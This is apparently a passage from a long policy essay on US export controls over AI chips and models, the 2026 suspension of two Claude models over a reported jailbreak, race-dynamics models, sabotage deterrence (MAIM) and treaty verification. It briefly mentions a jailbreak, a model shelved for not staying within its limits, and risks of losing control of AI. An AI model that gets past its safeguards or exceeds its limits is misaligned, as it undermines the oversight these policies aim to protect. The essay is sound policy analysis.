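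Defenders of the controls point out that China was already seeking self-sufficiency. The government set up a national chip fund of more than $20 billion in 2014, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan called for far more domestic production, several years before the restrictions on Huawei. But the controls may still have sped this up. Public money can pay for a factory, but it can't easily get Alibaba to choose a worse chip when a better one is on sale. Beijing now pushes companies towards Chinese chips, and it might have found that harder if American supply had never looked unreliable.

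This argument counts against controls on chips but not against controls on the machines that make them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) argues that broad chip bans are hastening China's rise, yet it wants to keep the allied limits on chipmaking machines. These views are consistent because the limits on machines stop Huawei from filling many of the orders that a chip ban sends its way.

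The controls also reduce American companies' sales, and therefore their money for research. The size of the loss depends on whether Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else. Kress said Nvidia had so many orders waiting that the rental rule wouldn't reduce its total revenue. The H200 is harder to judge. CNAS argues that it competes with Nvidia's Blackwell chips for scarce factory capacity, so selling it to China leaves fewer of the better chips for other customers. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), replies that the H200 and the newer Vera Rubin chips use separate supply chains. Both may be right, because they compare the H200 with different chips. The lost revenue seems small for Nvidia at present, but it would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

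China can also retaliate. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optical equipment and ammunition. It has suspended the ban until November 2027, according to *China threatens 'countermeasures'* in Tom's Hardware, but a separate truce on rare earths, which go into motors and weapons, expires on 10 January 2027. After the November rule on rentals, China's commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures without specifying any. The potential damage is hard to estimate, but a long interruption in rare-earth supplies could cost American industry far more than Nvidia's lost sales. China would also lose customers and give other countries a reason to open mines.

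The best way to tell which account is right would be to compare the AI computing power that Chinese factories produce each year with Nvidia's. Chinese output as a share of Nvidia's should keep falling towards the 1% that CFR predicts for 2027 in its median case if the controls are holding China back, and start to rise if they are mainly building up a competitor. The count would have to include chips from designers other than Huawei and leave out those that use dies from TSMC. Huawei has promised the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027. That chip would be Huawei's first to outperform the H200, which Nvidia began delivering in 2024. If Huawei produces it on time and in the millions, the critics will have a much stronger case.

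## Government control over who may use a model

Chip controls limit how much computing power a rival has, but they don't stop someone in China or Germany from using a model that an American company runs on its own chips in the United States. To prevent that, a government has to control the model itself, either by making the company refuse to serve certain people or by forbidding it to send them the weights.

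A company that offers a model only over a network keeps the weights, so it can cut off a customer in minutes and restore access later. A government can therefore wait until something goes wrong before restricting this kind of access. Nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it has left the company, so any restriction on sharing them has to work before then. But network access is much harder to restrict for some people and not others, because millions of people use closed frontier models this way and the company may know little about who they are, whereas few outsiders ever receive the weights.

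### How a conversation can be an export

American export law also applies to sharing information inside the United States. If a company there lets a foreign national see controlled technology or source code, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in the same office, that counts as an export to India. The rule doesn't count permanent residents of the United States as foreign.

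This idea is easier to apply to weights than to a model's answers. A foreign researcher who can open the weights file has arguably received technology, while a customer who asks the model to check a program receives only text, and most such text contains nothing that export law controls. The Commerce Department's old advice on rented chips, which WilmerHale quotes, rested on the similar point that the provider isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A developer could make much the same argument about a model that stays on its own servers.

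The department can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. A letter is much quicker than a new rule, but it still has to concern an export of some kind.

### The short life of the weights control

The first American control written for model weights was in the AI Diffusion Rule, the rule that also capped chip sales to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the weights of the most advanced closed models in a new category, ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN is a classification number for controlled items. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.)

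A company needed a licence to send a model's weights to any country if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bureau would refuse applications by default, according to LexBlog. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes large exceptions. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could send weights abroad without a licence if they stored them securely, except to countries under an arms embargo. The control also did not cover open-weight models or closed models weaker than the best open ones.

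The exemption for weaker models made sense, because there is little point in guarding a model that is worse than one anybody can download. The threshold was cruder. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4's training at five times the threshold and GPT-5's at only two-thirds of it, although GPT-5 is at least as good a model.

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the rule, including its control on model weights, went unenforced because Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told his officials not to apply it. The weights control remained in the regulations for 22 months, until the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed it along with a companion rule on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight.

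The United States therefore has no export rule specifically for frontier weights, although its general limits on dealing with military users and blacklisted organisations still apply. Its most drastic action against a frontier model so far concerned a service rather than weights.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 persuaded the White House that it needed to see such models early. The first draft of an order would have required a 90-day review before release. President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reports.

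On 2 June he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under its voluntary process, a developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The government helps the developer choose those partners, who get the model early so they can secure their systems. The order also asks agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models.

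The order's 30 days come before release to the partners, though people often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so a public launch could come much later.

The classified threshold also makes it hard for developers to plan, because they can't check for themselves whether a model is covered. The tests measure only cyber skills, so a model that was bad at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological virus would fall outside the process.

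The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the government's standards institute test major models before and after release. The order went further by giving an intelligence agency the lead and giving the government a say in who got a model first. The briefing warns that the review could miss dangers if a large developer declined to take part or 30 days proved too short. It adds that government systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models would attract attackers.

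The next intervention was compulsory. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models available.

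The shutdown affected Americans too because Anthropic couldn't quickly distinguish them from other users. An AI company typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location. None of these shows whether a user in Texas is American or German. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls based on nationality. Such controls would also have to cover a business customer's staff, since one account can serve thousands of people.

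Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the technique and considered it narrow. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic may be right, but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government didn't publish its evidence.

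A week into the shutdown, the administration said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Zvi's *AI #173* calls such a fix impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code must also be good at recognising insecure code. He has a point about the skill, since a request to find a bug reads the same whether the person asking wants to repair it or exploit it. But a developer can still block a particular jailbreak, or watch more closely for people who use it. The models returned in July, so officials evidently accepted something short of removing the skill.

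### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

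OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government. That could mean officials picked the partners, approved OpenAI's list or merely read it, which would give them very different degrees of power. An early user gets a head start in repairing its own software and perhaps an advantage over its competitors.

The order gave agencies until 1 August to write the detailed framework for covered models. They reportedly finished it in early August but didn't publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

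On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is public. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It concerns how companies supervise themselves and doesn't settle who may use their models.

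### Whether this is licensing

Executive Order 14409 doesn't make it illegal to act without permission, as a licensing system would, so a developer that ignored the review would break no law. The administration's clearest denial that it has created a licensing system is in section 3, which says that nothing in the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

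The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It says the June directive showed every developer what could happen to a company that displeased the government, leaving OpenAI little choice when officials made their request two weeks later. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had warned in June that the order's review periods and partner lists could become rules that companies felt obliged to follow.

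The Center also calls the directive a stark contradiction of the order. It probably wasn't one legally, because the disclaimer applies only to how section 3 is read, and another section preserves all of agencies' powers under other laws, including export law. But a developer reading the order on 2 June could reasonably have taken it as a promise that the government wouldn't suddenly take a model off the market, and the directive undermined that promise ten days later.

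GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for the Center's view, because a company that waits for approval before a launch is in much the same position as one that waits for a licence. But it is only one launch, and the wait was just 12 days. The claim that the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests has weaker support, since the reported reason for the June directive was a jailbreak, not a refusal to take part in a review. The leading companies also released at least five frontier models between 9 and 18 November, so if those needed approval, officials were granting it fairly freely.

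The arrangement is probably better described as "informal approval, backed by a credible threat" than as licensing. In some ways this is worse for a developer, because a normal licensing office publishes its criteria and deadlines, gives reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal. Here the threshold is classified and the framework is secret, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court challenges. The Center imagines a president letting the Republican Party use the newest model before an election while keeping it from the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public would have no reliable way to find out.

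The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a model quickly, and that the June action may have been justified. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, review by judges and possibly a vote to overturn them.

### Amodei's case for a power to block

On 10 June, two days before the directive arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that failed mandatory safety tests, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government power to block or deter models with a significant risk of causing a catastrophe, but warned against regulation that was too broad.

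Anthropic could consistently hold this view and object to the directive, because it had asked for a decision based on tests and standards and received a letter with no explanation. A sceptic could answer that companies are usually less supportive of a government power once it has been used on them.

Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on using AI to build its successors, and a general power to slow the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then stop a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model.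 They could also block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. An expert agency would set those levels, and Amodei suggests no figures.

| | What it can stop | What sets it off | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; it invites developers to give access for up to 30 days | Cyber skills above a classified threshold | None |
| Directive of 12 June | Use by foreign nationals | A reported jailbreak | Export law |
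| September accord | Nothing; companies promise controls and audits | A company's signature | None |
| Amodei's proposal | Releases, training runs and internal use | Unacceptable risk, or capability that outruns safety | Would need an act of Congress |

A government power over how developers use their models internally would matter a great deal. Several of the year's worst incidents happened during tests and training, before the public could use the models involved, so controls on customers would not have affected them.

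David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, had attacked an earlier version of the idea in August. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle licensing offices known for long queues. He expected models to wait in line for tests while China won, and thought the costs would protect large companies from smaller competitors.

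At the frontier's recent pace, a 30-day queue would set developers back by about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a 90-day queue by about three and a half. A drug-style review lasting a year would set them back by 14 points, which is more than the usual American lead over China. Sacks is right that a slow regulator could lose that lead, but that is as much an argument for strict deadlines as for having no regulator. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies. Small firms would be exempt, but the law could still make it more expensive for one of them to reach the frontier.

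Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a different complaint on the day the November essay appeared. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he said Amodei wrote pages about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The events of June make this complaint hard to dismiss. The Center's safeguards would help only if courts could act within days.

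Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far too short to allow this without an agreement with China.

Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one, and notes that the company had already told investors in October of a delay of more than a month. The delay may still be real, since lying in a stock market filing is risky. But the lack of outside verification supports Amodei's own argument that the public shouldn't have to rely on voluntary promises.

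His proposals have a better chance than they would have had a year earlier. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that public concern about AI and large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

### What Britain lost for a month

At the White House's request, Britain's testing body, AISI, lost early access to new models from September until October. Britain is a close ally and AISI is respected, so this experience is a good measure of how much a foreign government can rely on American models.

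AISI could still have tested the models after they went on sale, but early access gives it time to warn British organisations before attackers can use a model. AISI also depends on developers for special versions, such as the version of GPT-6 Astra without safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't sell. Even a country with money, good staff and plenty of computers may be unable to do this work without the developer's help.

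The White House needed only a request, not an export directive, to stop these tests. The companies had given Britain early access voluntarily, and Britain had no legal right to it. If the secret framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, Britain may now have access only through an exception that Washington could withdraw.

The June directive was a broader test, and it barred allies on the same terms as rivals, a civil servant in London as much as an engineer in Beijing. The old weights control had at least favoured companies from allied countries. British users could still switch to an older Claude model or to one of Anthropic's American competitors. Cutting them off from all American AI would take directives to several companies at once, which would do far more damage to the United States and is therefore less likely.

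A ministry's cheapest protection is the ability to switch suppliers quickly, with a stored open-weight model or a national one as a backup. AISI can't protect itself this way because its job is to test the newest models, which have no substitute.

### Selling a product that Washington may switch off

The American government restricts some models, but it is also trying to get the world to use American AI. An order Trump signed in July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports selected proposals with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. In February 2026 the government added a scheme to include partner countries' leading AI companies, their "national champions", in the packages. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its limits on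 rented chips in November, it also said it wanted "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

Exports bring in money for research and give foreign engineers a reason to build on American systems instead of Huawei's or Alibaba's. They also give Washington influence, because a country that depends on American models has more to lose in a dispute.

Every use of that influence makes the product harder to sell. Business contracts for online services commonly promise 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were off for at least 18 days, about 50 times that long. Customers could switch to other Claude models, but a foreign tax office planning ten years ahead will still want to know whether a shutdown could happen again. A customer who downloaded GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model released in the same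 month as the directive, doesn't have to worry that an order from Washington or Beijing will cut off access to it.

Selling abroad makes control harder. Having more foreign accounts makes distillers harder to detect, and resellers make it harder for a developer to know who is using its model. If an export package includes running a closed model in a foreign data centre, a copy of the weights may sit outside the country, where it might be easier to steal. Once allied hospitals and ministries depend on a model, cutting off all foreign users would do so much harm that the US government may hesitate even when it has a good reason.

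The government could ease this conflict by deciding in advance how it would treat allies. It could exempt named countries from a directive, or bar only the dangerous function, such as unsupervised searches for software flaws. It could also promise allied governments an explanation within a few days of a suspension, and let each suspension lapse after a fortnight unless officials renewed it. Buyers would then have more assurance of supply. A promise never to suspend a model would go too far, since the government might need to respond to a serious jailbreak within hours.

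## How rival states respond: racing, sabotage and agreement

American officials present their limits on chips and models as a defence against a dangerous rival. Beijing sees the chip controls as another attempt to hold China back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Each government may believe it is only protecting itself, yet can still make the other less safe.

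In what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, a state that feels threatened builds up its strength. Its rival can't be sure that the new strength is only for defence, so it builds up too, and both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI models for cyber operations, for example, look the same in either role.

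Fear of a rival can also rest on bad information. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programme. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few. This mistake is less likely with AI because companies sell their models, but outsiders still can't see the unreleased ones.

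The security dilemma assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. If one wants to dominate the other, its rival's restraint won't reassure it and may encourage it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure to cut corners on safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

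In the model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what winning would be worth. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as:

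s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the follower. This level is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 minus the safety level.

With e = 1 and D = 0.5, the leader keeps its safety at 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If the follower then steals some of the leader's methods and halves the gap to D = 0.25, the risk rises to 75%, even though the leader still wins.

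| Lead (D) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |

In this model, only the ratio of the lead (D) to the enmity (e) matters, so halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. A chip control that doubled the American lead would achieve nothing if it also made each side twice as afraid of losing.

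Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that can see a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and e = 1, their formulas give a two-team race a 50% risk when nobody knows any team's capability and 67% when everybody knows them all. With five teams and full knowledge, the risk is 83%.

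That result weakens the case for both spying and inspections, since both give states a clearer view of each other. However, the model does not let the teams make a deal, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

### What the model leaves out

These percentages aren't forecasts, because a lead of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any number of months. They also depend heavily on the choice of e. Someone who thinks an AI disaster could kill everyone would have to think very badly of a Chinese or American victory to put e near 1.

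The model also assumes that safety work always slows development. In practice a developer may need safety to have a usable product, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for not staying within its limits. Safety research also spreads. If the leader finds a way to contain its agents with little delay and publishes it, the follower becomes safer without falling further behind. A theft could even reduce the risk, reversing the result in the example, if a careless thief also took the leader's safety methods and used them, though a thief in a hurry may not bother.

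Uncertainty about the lead can raise the risk or change which team wins. With e still at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead but believes it is only 0.25 ahead will unnecessarily cut its safety to 0.25, raising the risk from 50% to 75%. A leader that is 0.25 ahead but believes it is 0.5 ahead will keep its safety at 0.5 and lose to a follower whose safety is just under 0.25. The risk is then about 75%, as it would have been if the leader had known its true lead.

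Real development also takes many steps, and rivals can react along the way. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which careless developers spend nothing on precautions and move faster than careful ones. If carelessness makes a team 25% faster, it finishes a 40-round race eight rounds early, so carelessness brings a large advantage in a long race. But a long race also lets each state check whether the other kept its promises in the last round, and stop cooperating if it didn't. Two rivals who expect to deal with each other for years may therefore both stay careful, even when the one-shot model predicts that they would cut corners. This requires that each can see what the other did. It also requires that no single round decides the race, which people who expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough doubt.

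How careful a developer is also depends on who a disaster would harm. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster harms every team equally, while in *To regulate or not* the risk falls on the careless developer. A faulty agent that wrecks its own developer's network gives the developer a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do, but an AI that nobody can control would endanger everyone.

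### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, and argue that those beliefs are reasons not to. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Artificial superintelligence would give the state that had it a decisive military advantage.
2. States act rationally and care most about survival.
3. A state that is losing the race therefore expects to end up at the winner's mercy. It may prefer to attack while it still can, so a race makes war between great powers more likely.
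4. A race leaves less time to make sure that people can control the system, and a system able to defeat a great power would be catastrophic if they couldn't.
5. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over courts, legislators and voters at home.
6. A race therefore endangers the survival and the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

The danger of war depends on whether the losing state also believes the first premise. When American officials raised runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as an almost theoretical problem, according to four people who attended. A government that doubts superintelligence is near won't start a war to prevent it, though it might change its mind late and in a panic. Someone who doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage, as Jeffrey Ding does, has less reason to fear such a war,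 but also much less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers for how well things turn out for one of them:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, because holding back is better if the rival does too. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above one half. If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival to hold back no longer makes restraint the better choice.

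Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether winning alone is better than both sides holding back. Katzke and Futerman think it isn't, because the winner might lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone confident that AI can be controlled could reasonably value winning more highly.

A shared risk of catastrophe may not stop a race. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals press ahead however large the catastrophe could be. Suppose whoever deploys a powerful AI first gains 10, but deployment by either side has a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 1,000. A state that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces an expected loss of 200 whatever it does, so it is better off deploying first and gaining the 10. This would still be true if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse.

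But waiting can be the better choice if it gives even a small chance that the rival waits too. With these numbers, any chance above 5% is enough (5% of 200 is 10), and the worse the catastrophe, the smaller the chance needed. This is a good reason to pursue an agreement even if it will probably fail. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

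### Whether a lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to stay ahead reply that a lead gives a state time to be careful. A state can spend six months on safety tests at the most dangerous stage if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. The race model supports this argument, since the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead. If the rival is also less careful, letting it win would be worse for everyone.

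*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as a policy with two priorities, avoiding anything that slows a state's own development and trying to slow its competitors'. Someone who wants a lead in order to be cautious also wants to slow competitors, but is willing to slow down at home. This position is consistent and avoids some of Katzke and Futerman's criticism, but only if the leader really does slow down when it matters.

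So far there is little sign of the United States using its lead over China to slow down. In November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, about a fifth of the average American lead of seven months. But Anthropic's American competitors are much closer behind it than any Chinese company is, and they would overtake it long before it had used up the national lead. To use that lead, Washington would have to slow all its developers at once. Bessent, the treasury secretary, has instead called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

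*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China wouldn't start a preventive war. He would also need the United States to be able to frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules, or to overthrow the Chinese government at a bearable cost. This is a real difficulty, because a lead that allows a long pause could also terrify the other side. A lead of a few months is less provocative but allows only a short delay.

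A lead may also make a government more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve discussions with China (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, notes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

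### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A state that is behind could also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that this possibility could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, so it has little reason to try.

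The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a "deterrence dynamic which may soon exist between major powers" rather than calling for attacks.

For MAIM to work, states have to see enough of each other's projects to recognise a dangerous one. They need to know where the large data centres are and what the researchers inside are trying to do. The developer also has to know that rivals can see and attack its project. The main trigger for an attack would be an attempt to reach superintelligence by letting AI systems improve AI with few people involved, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". Ordinary commercial AI should be safe from attack.

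A state that saw such a project would start with the mildest measures, such as having an insider or a hacker covertly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a strike on one data centre for the start of a general war. They also want large data centres built far from cities, and inspections to show that peaceful projects are peaceful. Escalation should then stop early, because a developer that expects to lose its project gains more by giving it up than by fighting for it.

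Sabotage of this kind has precedents. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. Iran replaced them and carried on. An AI developer could probably recover too, because it saves copies of the model's weights throughout a training run. If it keeps one at another site, an attack destroys chips and delays training but doesn't erase most of the work.

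Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack. Under MAIM, it threatens to attack something a rival is still building, which is closer to a preventive strike on a weapons programme. The attacker would need excellent intelligence to know when to act, and might start the war it hoped to avoid.

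David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more sympathetic. In *Refining MAIM* (2025) he looks for changes that would make the deterrence work. He worries that the red line is unclear and comes too late, because once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, spies may not notice in time and leaders may have only days to decide. He would draw the line earlier, at activities that are easier to observe.

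A red line on self-improving AI is already hard to place. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, says that self-improvement has already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. If he is right, a ban on any AI help with AI research would already be broken. The line would have to depend on how much of the work AI does, which is very hard to measure from outside.

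Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a large AI project is hard to hide from foreign intelligence agencies, and that deterrence has worked before despite imperfect information and vague red lines. They add that governments can make red lines clearer by talking, and they ask what the critics would do instead. They seem right that a state would notice a huge project, but it is less clear that the state could tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. Runs also fail for innocent reasons, and a nervous government could easily have mistaken DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei chips for sabotage.

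Critics also point out that a developer can spread its chips out. The 165,000 H100s needed for a Grok 4-sized run could be divided among 20 sites, each with about 8,250 chips and using about 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary commercial data centres use. If an attacker destroyed five of the sites, the remaining chips could finish a 100-day run in about 133 days, so the attacker would have risked a war to delay the run by about a month. Dispersal clearly favours the developer over the saboteur, although training across distant sites is slower and harder, and a rival might count the delay as a success.

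States would have strong reason to disperse their AI projects. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its weapons work into a much larger secret programme. Developers who feared sabotage would probably also bury, guard and hide their data centres, so rivals would know less about what was inside. MAIM could therefore bring back the fear and bad information it was supposed to manage.

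### What states could check

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to catch cheating. The largest data centres are easy to find because satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or recommending products to shoppers.

Few companies make AI chips, so inspectors could compare the serial numbers of those in a data centre with the factories' records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, including its data and code. The inspectors would repeat a short stretch of the run and check that it led from one fingerprint to the next.

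Inspectors wouldn't have to check many chips. Suppose a country had declared three million, and 165,000 of them were secretly doing a forbidden run. That is 5.5% of the total, so the chance that 80 chips picked at random would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.945⁸⁰ ≈ 99%

Undeclared chips are the harder problem. By the median estimate, smugglers took nearly enough chips to China in 2024 for the whole training run. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, because otherwise Huawei could supply a secret data centre with chips that appear in no foreign record. Location checks could show that declared chips were still in place, but they wouldn't find undeclared ones.

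Better training methods would gradually make cheating easier. If they keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, then after two years a developer could match today's 165,000-chip run with about 21,000 chips. A limit on the size of training runs would have to fall at the same rate to keep the same level of capability out of reach. Inspecting about 670 chips at random from a total of three million would still give a 99% chance of catching the smaller run. But a secret data centre would need only an eighth of the chips and power, so it would be much easier to hide.

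Companies would also object to inspectors reading their training code, because rival states would want to see it. Inspectors could run their checks on trusted computers that never left the developer's building. Each country would still have to be satisfied that those computers reported results accurately, and governments would have to build and test them before relying on them in a treaty.

Other promises would be even harder to check. Outsiders can't easily see what a company learns from its experiments or how it uses a finished model internally. An army's promise to keep people in charge of its weapons leaves almost nothing to inspect, because the same drone can wait for a person's approval or act without it.

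### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

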